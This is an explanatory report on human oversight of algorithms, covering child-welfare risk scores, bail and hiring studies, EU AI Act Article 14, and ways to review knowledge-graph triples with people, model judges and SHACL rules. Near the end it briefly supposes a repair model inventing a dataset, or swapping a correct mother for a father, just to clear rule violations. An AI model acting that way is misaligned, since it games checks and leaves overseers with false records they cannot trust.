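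Name matching probably also produced a higher error rate for Hispanic customers than for white customers. In a brief supporting Ramirez, the UC Berkeley Center for Consumer Law and Economic Justice (2021) and two other groups pointed out that Hispanic surnames dominate the list. Hispanic Americans also share surnames more often than white Americans do, and 26 surnames covered a quarter of the Hispanic population in the 2010 census. A Hispanic customer is therefore more likely to have the same name as somebody on the list. The reasoning is sound, but it comes from advocates who had no count of false matches by ethnicity.

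### Workers who overrode wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely a child is to enter foster care or be the subject of another report. Like a knowledge graph, the model depends on joined records, including a family's past contact with welfare services and the courts.

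For a time, a fault made the tool treat some of these records as zeros, so it showed workers wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. If the workers had simply followed the tool, they would have investigated families with the same displayed score equally often.

Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. The workers seem to have been right, because the county later provided services in more than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

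Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. The tool flagged families with the highest scores for a "mandatory" investigation, which workers could decline only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of all flagged families and 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake. At lower scores, they treated overestimates much like correct scores. They may have worried more about missing an abused child than about investigating a family unnecessarily.

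A "correct" score here is the one the tool would have shown without the fault, which may differ from the child's real risk. The study therefore shows that people can compensate for a faulty calculation, but not that they can correct bias in a model that works as designed. After the county introduced the tool, the share of reports that workers investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers' overrides widened the racial gap.

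### Fairer than what?

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares workers' decisions with those the same tool would have made alone, assuming it investigated every family with a score of 15 or more. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points with the tool alone, compared with 9 when workers used the tool.

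The county later supplied better data, and the team repeated the analysis. The table uses the new figures, from *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

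The workers' decisions were much more equal than the tool's would have been. But they were only slightly more equal than before the county had a tool, and the 0.7-point difference could easily come from changes in which families people reported. In this case, human review seems to have kept the tool from making decisions less fair, without reducing the unfairness that already existed.

The comparison also depends on a policy that the county never adopted. Following the tool alone would have meant investigating 58% of children, more than the workers did, and a different cut-off would change the gap between Black and white children. For example, the mandatory flag covered 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. That gap of 11.7 points is smaller than 17.9 points but still larger than the workers' gap.

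Equal rates aren't necessarily fair, either. Cheng and colleagues point out that a higher rate may be justified if children in one group face more danger. Accuracy could help settle this, but the accuracy result reversed in new data. In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children, and workers with the tool were right for 46.5%. In the new data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think they can say which is more accurate.

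Part of the problem with the old data was an entity-linking error, with mistakes in the identification numbers that apparently included several numbers for the same child. The team also changed which reports it excluded, so it's unclear how much these errors mattered. But the episode shows that duplicate records of a person can distort a fairness audit as well as the decisions it examines.

The workers' routine may have helped them resist the tool. A caseworker first gathered information and recommended whether to investigate, then ran the tool. A supervisor saw both the recommendation and the tool's output and made the final decision. Workers could also ignore records they thought irrelevant. In a GroupLens post about the study (2022), one worker says that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". If Black parents have more such records on average, discounting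 old ones would narrow the gap.

This resistance may not last. According to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, less experienced call screeners followed the risk scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made these decisions before the tool existed. As the senior workers leave, the county could lose some of its ability to catch the tool's mistakes.

### A randomised trial with real families

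The Allegheny studies compare what happened with what might have happened, whereas Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial of a similar tool with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided together whether to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could also see a risk score.

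The score summarised the family's history but did not account for the new allegation. The team heard the allegation read aloud before looking at the score, which they were free to ignore. The tool changed which families the teams investigated, but not the overall share they investigated.

Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), so there is evidence of an overall benefit, but it is not overwhelming.

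The results on fairness are encouraging but less certain. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income were about half as large with the tool, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Only about 170 of the children were recorded as Black. The effect on investigations was clearer. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children much more often than others, even after Grimon and Mills adjusted for risk. With the tool, teams investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, and Grimon and Mills detected no resulting increase in harm.

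This trial gave people an algorithm to help them make decisions, so it doesn't directly test whether adding human review to an algorithm helps. Letting the algorithm decide alone was neither legal nor practical, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate what it would have done. They found that people using the tool would probably have made better and fairer decisions than the tool alone, particularly for Hispanic and low-income children. These estimates are weaker evidence than the trial itself because nobody observed the outcomes of the algorithm's decisions.

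### Judges, recruiters and lenders

Human discretion has had the opposite effect in court. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) examined bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation but could depart from the recommendation. According to a summary by Cheng and colleagues, the judges' decisions were more racially unequal than both the algorithm's recommendations and judges' decisions before the algorithm was introduced.

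De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two causes. Judges in counties with larger white populations followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The overrides alone can create a gap. Suppose an algorithm recommends release without bail for 100 Black and 100 white defendants with the same risk. If judges demand bail from 30 of the Black defendants and 20 of the white ones, they introduce a gap of ten percentage points.

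Judges can also be selective about which errors they correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a Maryland study in which people had miscalculated recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges tended to accept recommendations that were too lenient but discount those that were too harsh, so their corrections mostly favoured the defendant. The child welfare workers, by contrast, were better at spotting danger that the tool had missed.

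In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment to test whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating in hiring and lending. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some received recommendations from a generic AI that discriminated, and others from one the researchers had programmed to be fair.

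The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias when they used the fair AI, though their own prejudices still affected the results. Fixing the AI therefore helped more than relying on people to notice its bias. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

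Perhaps the participants couldn't see the discrimination. Choosing one well-qualified man over one well-qualified woman may look reasonable, and discrimination becomes clear only across many decisions, as does a disparity in a graph's error rates.

A laboratory experiment at the University of Washington supports the same conclusion. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, people who chose job candidates with an AI's help reproduced its bias. When participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious associations, the bias fell by 13%, which would still leave most of it in place.

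### Can a human check make a bad system look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that such policies can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but research suggests that people often can't. An agency that promises human oversight can therefore adopt a faulty tool with a false sense of security. If the tool harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the worker who failed to stop it.

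Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm, then provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should be able to examine both before the agency adopts the tool.

An experiment described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) supports part of this argument. Letting people adjust an automated system's decisions made them more willing to use the system but made the decisions less accurate. The TransUnion case is similar. The company sold alerts that were almost all wrong and, in its letters, left someone else to verify them.

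The Allegheny results are the best reply to Green. Workers there corrected many wrong scores, and an automatic policy would probably have been less fair. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that systems should let people contradict the machine. Green's demand for evidence still stands, but the results show that some kinds of oversight could meet it, although the kind the Joint Research Centre tested would not.

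In the successful cases, workers had information that the score lacked, such as the details of the new allegation, and could look at the original records. They could override the score, although overriding the highest scores in Allegheny required a supervisor's approval. They considered the case before seeing the score, and they didn't decide alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it also helped that the Allegheny workers had learned to make these decisions without the tool. None of the studies varied these conditions one at a time, so it's unclear which mattered most, but in Colorado the tool improved fairness more in larger teams.

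Information and authority are not enough to make reviewers' decisions fairer. The Kentucky judges had both, and their overrides made outcomes less equal. The salesman had the birth dates and didn't use them. Reviewers who can override a machine can correct its bias or add their own, so an organisation has to check which they are doing.

### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system.

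Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely too much on the system. Awareness is a weak defence, judging by the trial in Pakistan, where even physicians with AI training did worse when the advice was flawed. The article does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must verify it separately. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate. The two-person check is the part of Article 14 closest to checking a link in a graph, because reviewers must decide whether two records belong to the same person.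 But it doesn't cover matches based only on names, like the one that affected Ramirez.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply to the decisions discussed here. The original start date for high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it with an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include those for hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

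### From case files to triples

A graph reviewer could reject the triple (Sergio Ramirez, appears on, sanctions list) in seconds if the screen also showed the birth dates. Albright's findings are another reason to compare reviewers' rejection rates across groups.

In one respect, graph reviewers have an easier job than child welfare workers and judges, who have to predict what will happen. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people are less reliable at forecasting than at tasks such as recognising a dog in a picture. A graph reviewer might instead have to decide whether two records describe the same man, which a birth date or passport number can often settle.

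In other respects, graph reviewers are in a worse position. They seldom see the person affected and may not know what the graph will be used for. A worker deciding whether to investigate a family knows what is at stake, but a reviewer can't judge how much harm a false link might do when either a historian or a bank might use the graph.

Reviewers also rarely learn the outcome of their decisions. In Allegheny County, when a worker decided to investigate, an investigator visited the family and the county recorded whether it provided services. De-Arteaga and colleagues could check the overrides against these records. A graph reviewer who approved a false link to the sanctions list would probably never hear about the customer who couldn't buy a car.

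A decision about a triple can also affect far more people than a decision about one case. If a bank, a landlord and an employer all use the same graph, one false link can hurt someone three times, and correcting it can prevent all three harms. The evidence from child welfare can't show how large these effects would be, because each override there concerned one report about one family.

The affected person can supply some of the missing feedback, but only after learning of the mistake. According to the Ninth Circuit, TransUnion's staff repeatedly told Ramirez by phone that his credit report had no alert. The company removed the alert after he consulted a lawyer and complained in writing.

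## How should review be organised, and can other models do the checking?

The salesman who turned Sergio Ramirez away could see the birth dates on the report, but the dealership's process didn't require him to compare them. A team reviewing a knowledge graph can organise the work so that reviewers have to look at the evidence. The table lists six ways to do this and how far researchers have tested them.

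| Design choice | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judge first, then see the machine's answer | Reduce anchoring | Tested outside knowledge graphs, with partial success |
| Choose a label instead of approving one | Prevent automatic approval | Recommended, with indirect evidence that it does little alone |
| Show the source passage | Expose lost conditions and wrong entities | Recommended |
| Plant known errors | Measure the reviewers | Used in experiments, untested as a routine |
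| Use two independent reviewers | Reveal mistakes and unclear rules | Agreement often measured, gain in accuracy rarely |
| Allow "cannot tell" | Separate doubt from rejection | One small comparison |

### Before and after the machine's answer

In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) had people at the language-learning company Duolingo label sentences in 11 languages by what they reveal about the speaker, such as "parent" or "vegetarian". The annotators gave their own labels before anyone considered a model's answer. A senior expert then examined some of the cases where the model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The team chose this order to limit anchoring, but did not compare it with any other.

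Experiments support hiding the AI's answer from reviewers at first. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made decisions about tutoring, some with an AI's help. When the AI was wrong, people who saw no suggestion made fewer mistakes than people who saw one. Among those who saw only the AI's label, tutors were wrong in 66% of these cases and online workers in 75.5%.

But anchoring can return once reviewers see the AI's answer. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), people made their own estimate before they saw the AI's. On average they then moved about halfway towards it, whether or not this improved their answer, and further under time pressure. Someone who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 60% would typically end up near 40%. Judging first is still worthwhile if the team stores both answers, because the first shows what the reviewer thought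 without help.

Reviewing a knowledge graph requires an extra step, because the triple under review is the machine's answer. A reviewer could see the darvexin passage with "darvexin" and "fluconazole" highlighted, and choose the relation and its direction before the triple appears. That would probably expose the reversed triple. This takes longer than clicking "accept", so a team might do it only for a sample of triples.

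*Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for evaluating chatbots and other AI applications that uses a weaker safeguard. Reviewers see a model's proposed label but must select a label themselves rather than approve or reject the model's. In a three-week pilot with no comparison group, eight testers reviewed about 40 outputs. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment suggests that this safeguard does little on its own. Their crowdworkers moved strongly towards GPT-4's labels even when they had to select every label themselves, because they could still see the suggestions.

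### Evidence on the screen

According to Lamichhane and Yue, reviewers usually read the source sentence and judge whether the triple represents it accurately and completely. They need the text to judge completeness, as the missing kidney condition in the darvexin graph shows. None of the studies described here compared reviewers who saw the passage with reviewers who didn't, so we don't know how much seeing it helps.

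When software extracts a triple, it can also store the evidence for it. *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (Beer, Klochko and d'Aquin, 2026) does this for a graph of machine learning models used in materials science. For example, a triple recording that a model has seven layers points to the table in the source paper that gives the number.

The reviewer also needs the text around the quotation. If the software quotes only "Darvexin treats RA", the reviewer can't see the condition that the triple left out. A summary written by a model carries a similar risk. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) warns that model-written descriptions of entities help a judge understand a triple but can also bias the judge.

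### Measuring the reviewers

To measure how many errors a reviewer misses, a team can add triples it knows are wrong to the queue, count how many the reviewer catches, and then delete all the added triples. It can measure false rejections the same way, using triples it knows are correct. Both sets can complement an audit by group.

The results can correct an audit. Suppose reviewers accept a share A of the sampled triples. If they accept a share a of the wrong triples and reject a share b of the correct ones, then:

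precision = (A − a) / (1 − a − b)

In the earlier example of an audit that reports 92% for a graph with 90% precision, a is 20% and b is zero, so the formula gives (0.92 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 90%. The accuracy of this correction depends on how well a is estimated. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the Wilson interval for the true catch rate runs from 67% to 89%, which puts a between 11% and 33%.

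The planted errors must also be as hard to spot as real ones. Anyone would reject the triple (darvexin, treats, Paris), so catching it is no evidence of the reviewer's skill. Wrong triples that experts found earlier in the same software's output make better tests.

The medical experiments that gave doctors deliberately wrong advice used this method once, to study people, and none of the studies here tested it as a routine part of review. The closest study is *Bias in the Loop* (2025), in which people corrected software's annotations of tables of emissions data. They had a slight tendency to report too few errors. Neither bonuses for the best performers nor the software's accuracy on the first three screens made a meaningful difference. People with less favourable attitudes to AI were more accurate, although more than half of the participants had skipped the survey that measured those attitudes.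 A team therefore has reason to measure each reviewer's performance instead of relying on pay or instructions.

### What a second reviewer adds

When two people check the same labels separately, their disagreements can reveal mistakes that neither would notice alone. For *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026), two Luxembourgish speakers checked software-labelled names in the same 500 sentences. They agreed on 414 sentences, with a kappa of 0.66, and settled the other 86 by discussion. Each spent six hours on the task, so the second reading doubled the checking time.

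The same six hours could have been spent on a single reading of another 500 sentences. None of these studies compared the two uses of the time. Gao, Monroe and colleagues saved effort by having one annotator per language and a senior expert who audited some of the labels. Tan and colleagues say that several annotators would be better, but would take more effort and could slow the work down.

### "Cannot tell"

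Reviewers who can only accept or reject have to guess when there is too little evidence to decide. *BLADE* (2026) lets three model judges label a triple "true", "false" or "uncertain". It excludes the triple if two judges choose "uncertain", or if one chooses "true" and another "false". It doesn't use a fourth model to break the tie, because a forced decision would hide the uncertainty.

Yi, Minot and Lee (2026), in *GRACE*, compared how a model and people use this option. Their software splits a language model's answers about research papers into single claims and compares these with trusted sources. Validators check some of the claims that the sources neither support nor contradict, and those they confirm join the trusted set. The claims are sentences, not triples, but the decision is similar. Fifteen graduate students and a language model, GPT-4.1, judged the same 29 claims:

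| Validator | Confirmed | Rejected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| Students | 11 | 17 | 1 |

The students rejected at least 11 claims that the model had confirmed or left open. Yi and colleagues had no gold standard, so they interpret this as a difference in decisiveness rather than accuracy. The model may have failed to reject false claims, or the students may have rejected true ones.

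A language model then answered 48 questions using each set of validated claims, and got nine right (18.75%) both times. The equal scores are weak evidence that the validators were equally good. The model had got eight right before any validation, so the test could hardly have separated a good validator from a bad one.

The abstentions left more claims unresolved, with an average of 2.93 per paper after the model's review compared with 2.07 after the students' review. A team that allows "cannot tell" as an answer therefore needs somewhere to send those cases, such as a reviewer with more expertise or better sources.

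### How well do model judges match experts?

A model judge can do about as well as another person when the question is simple. For their climate graph, Acharya and colleagues asked three annotators and Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a passage supported a triple. Kappa between the model and each annotator ranged from 0.64 to 0.70, about the same as between the annotators themselves. Kappa between the model and the annotators' majority vote was 0.80.

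A related model did far worse on the commentaries on Nachmanides. Miller and colleagues compared two model judges with their two specialists on the 60 relations where the specialists agreed. Kappa was 0.35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Gemini's agreement with the specialists was barely better than chance. Gemini had also produced all the quality scores reported for the team's graphs. Miller and colleagues therefore use those scores only to compare graphs, not to measure accuracy.

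Much of the difficulty lay in naming the relation. When only one of the two judges called a relation wrong, the problem was its label in 61% of cases, while the relation was invented in only 12%. A judge may recognise an invented relation but still be unable to tell "identifies" from "associates" in a thirteenth-century argument.

Good overall agreement can also hide harmful mistakes. In *Supporting System Testing with a Multi-Agent LLM-based Framework for Knowledge Graph Extraction* (2026), kappa between people and the judge was 0.72 to 0.80, yet the judge missed some wrong extractions and reported errors that did not exist. For *GRID* (2026), a system that builds graphs from security reports, people and the judge agreed on 86% of 378 items. People accepted 27.9% of the triples the judge had rejected and rejected 12.4% of those it had accepted. Deleting everything the judge rejected would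 therefore have removed many correct triples.

The true disagreement may be larger, because the *GRID* reviewers saw the judge's verdict and only clicked to agree or disagree. *LLMpedia* (2026) reports 88% to 94% agreement on claims that its judge labelled supported or unverifiable, but its reviewers also saw the verdict. In a fair test, reviewers would give their own answers before seeing the judge's.

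A judge model's tools matter as well as its training. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases* compares three judges on triples from a language model's memory. Llama 4 Scout, which could search the web only with fixed queries, rated 19.9% of the triples false. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote their own queries, rated 1.7% and 1.4% false and many more as merely plausible. If a team deleted every triple rated false, it would lose about a fifth of its graph using Llama's ratings, but less than 2% using either of the other two.

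### A benchmark for checking graph facts

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) tested five models on 13,530 facts. The table shows F1 for finding false facts. Precision is the share of rejected facts that are false, and recall is the share of false facts that the model rejects.

| Test set | Facts | Correct | F1 from memory | F1 with web pages | Vote of four models, with web pages |
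|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 2,800 | 54% | 0.70–0.76 | 0.80–0.90 | 0.89 |
| DBpedia | 9,344 | 85% | 0.20–0.37 | 0.33–0.39 | 0.39 |
| YAGO | 1,386 | 99% | 0.01–0.03 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.02 |

The models were GPT-4o mini and four small open models, all from 2024 or earlier, so current ones should do considerably better. But some of the pattern arises because a very accurate graph contains so few errors that reviewers, whether human or model, reject mostly correct triples. A judge that rejects 90% of false facts and 10% of true ones would score 0.89 on FactBench, 0.73 on DBpedia and only 0.15 on YAGO. Such a judge is useful for choosing which facts people should check, but would do damage if it deleted facts by itself.

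The arithmetic doesn't explain why the models scored so far below 0.73 on DBpedia. FactBench's makers created its false facts by altering true ones, while those in DBpedia are errors from a real graph, which may be harder to recognise. The DBpedia test also covers 1,092 relations, compared with FactBench's ten, and Shami and colleagues suggest this variety made relevant web pages harder to find. Either way, a judge that scores well on artificial errors may still miss real ones.

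Teams can test a judge on their own data before using it. *BLADE* tests its three judges on 10,311 true and 10,311 false triples, and the plan was to discard the judges' labels if they failed. In *Kaleidoscope*, a judge is accepted only if its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for each label, exceeds 0.5 on human-labelled examples. That threshold is low, since random guessing between two equally common labels scores about 0.5. Tan and colleagues advise teams to set a threshold that suits their purpose.

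### When two checkers make the same mistake

In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, Stephen and Jha (2026) built a neuroscience graph from a textbook by having one language model extract triples and two others check them. They kept a triple only if both checkers answered "yes", which left 6,157 triples and removed 1,843 that they call faulty. They report no expert check of either group, so it's unclear how many of the removed triples were correct or how many of the remaining ones are wrong.

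The value of a second checker depends on whether it makes different mistakes. If two checkers each miss 20% of wrong triples and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they fail on the same triples, both miss 20%, and the second checker adds nothing. In general, when each checker misses a share m:

share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

r is the correlation between the checkers' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The table applies this to a graph with 75% precision. Each checker accepts 20% of wrong triples and 90% of correct ones, and r is the same for both kinds of mistake.

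| Checkers that must say "yes" | Wrong triples kept | Correct triples kept | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 90% | 93% |
| Two, independent | 4% | 81% | 98% |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 12% | 85.5% | 96% |
| Two, identical | 20% | 90% | 93% |

Requiring two approvals also costs correct triples, and independent checkers lose the most.

Language models' errors are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Using a judge from another provider, as Miller and colleagues did, is sensible but doesn't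 make the judge independent.

Newer models also share errors when they grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, examined the most confident errors of Jev, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text. Three language models repeated 96% of these errors, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. The study counted disagreements with human graders as errors, so some of the overlap may come from grading conventions that nobody had explained to the models.

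A model judge is most likely to miss an extractor's errors when both were trained on the same texts. Suppose an extractor trained on hundreds of papers that use the 2009 kidney formula adds a triple based on that formula, though the source passage doesn't support it. A judge trained on the same papers may approve the triple because it matches its training data, without checking it against the passage. The judge may therefore miss a far larger share of the errors that similar models tend to make than of errors planted at random.

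Making the judge quote the words in the passage that support a triple should help catch unsupported triples, because no such words exist for them. But if several judges share the same evidence and it is wrong, it can mislead them all. In Shami and colleagues' test, four voting models agreed more often when they were given web pages, but their vote never beat the best single model at finding false facts when all of them used those pages.

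A team can measure how often two checking models miss the same errors by running both on wrong triples that experts have found in the extractor's real output and counting how many both accept. If each model accepts 20 out of 100 and both accept the same 15, the second catches only five of the first one's 20 misses. People who reviewed only the triples on which the models disagree would not see those 15, so they also need to check a random sample of the triples on which the models agree.

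### What automatic rules catch

Rules don't depend on a model's training data, so they can catch some mistakes that several models share. SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, is a standard way to write rules for a graph. *From Metadata to Meaning* (2026) gives the example of a rule that every publication must have a citation, the authors' names and a DOI, which is a permanent identifier. Such rules can detect certain missing facts, which a reviewer can't do by looking at one triple at a time.

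Beer and colleagues used SHACL checks to guide repairs to their materials science graph. One rule requires every pre-training run, the first stage of a model's training, to list at least one dataset. The entry for the AlchemBERT model listed none. The software gave the error report and the original documents to a language model, which added a dataset, and the next check found no violation.

That check confirmed only that the entry now named a dataset, not that it named the right one. Beer and colleagues likewise note that a graph can pass every rule and still be incomplete or wrong. Their loop also continues until no violations remain, which could lead the repair model to invent a dataset if the paper never named one. A person should therefore check repairs against the source.

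A rule could require every drug in the darvexin graph to have at least one warning. The graph would pass because it includes the pregnancy warning, even though the warfarin and aspirin warnings are missing. Type rules, which missed the reversed fluconazole triple, would also miss the false facts in FactBench, because those were made by altering true facts while keeping the types valid.

Language models can write the rules, but someone has to check that the rules express the intended requirements. *NL2SHACL-Bench* (2026) tests how well models translate plain-language requirements into SHACL. The models usually produce valid code, but it often expresses a different requirement, for example by following one link in the graph where the rule needs two. The validator then enforces the wrong rule without warning. Planted errors are also useful for checking rules, because a rule that accepts a triple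 it should reject is faulty.

Even a rule that works as its author intended can enforce a bias in the ontology. If a rule requires every child to have one father and one mother, the software will reject a correct record of a child with two mothers. A model told to clear every violation might then replace one mother with a father.
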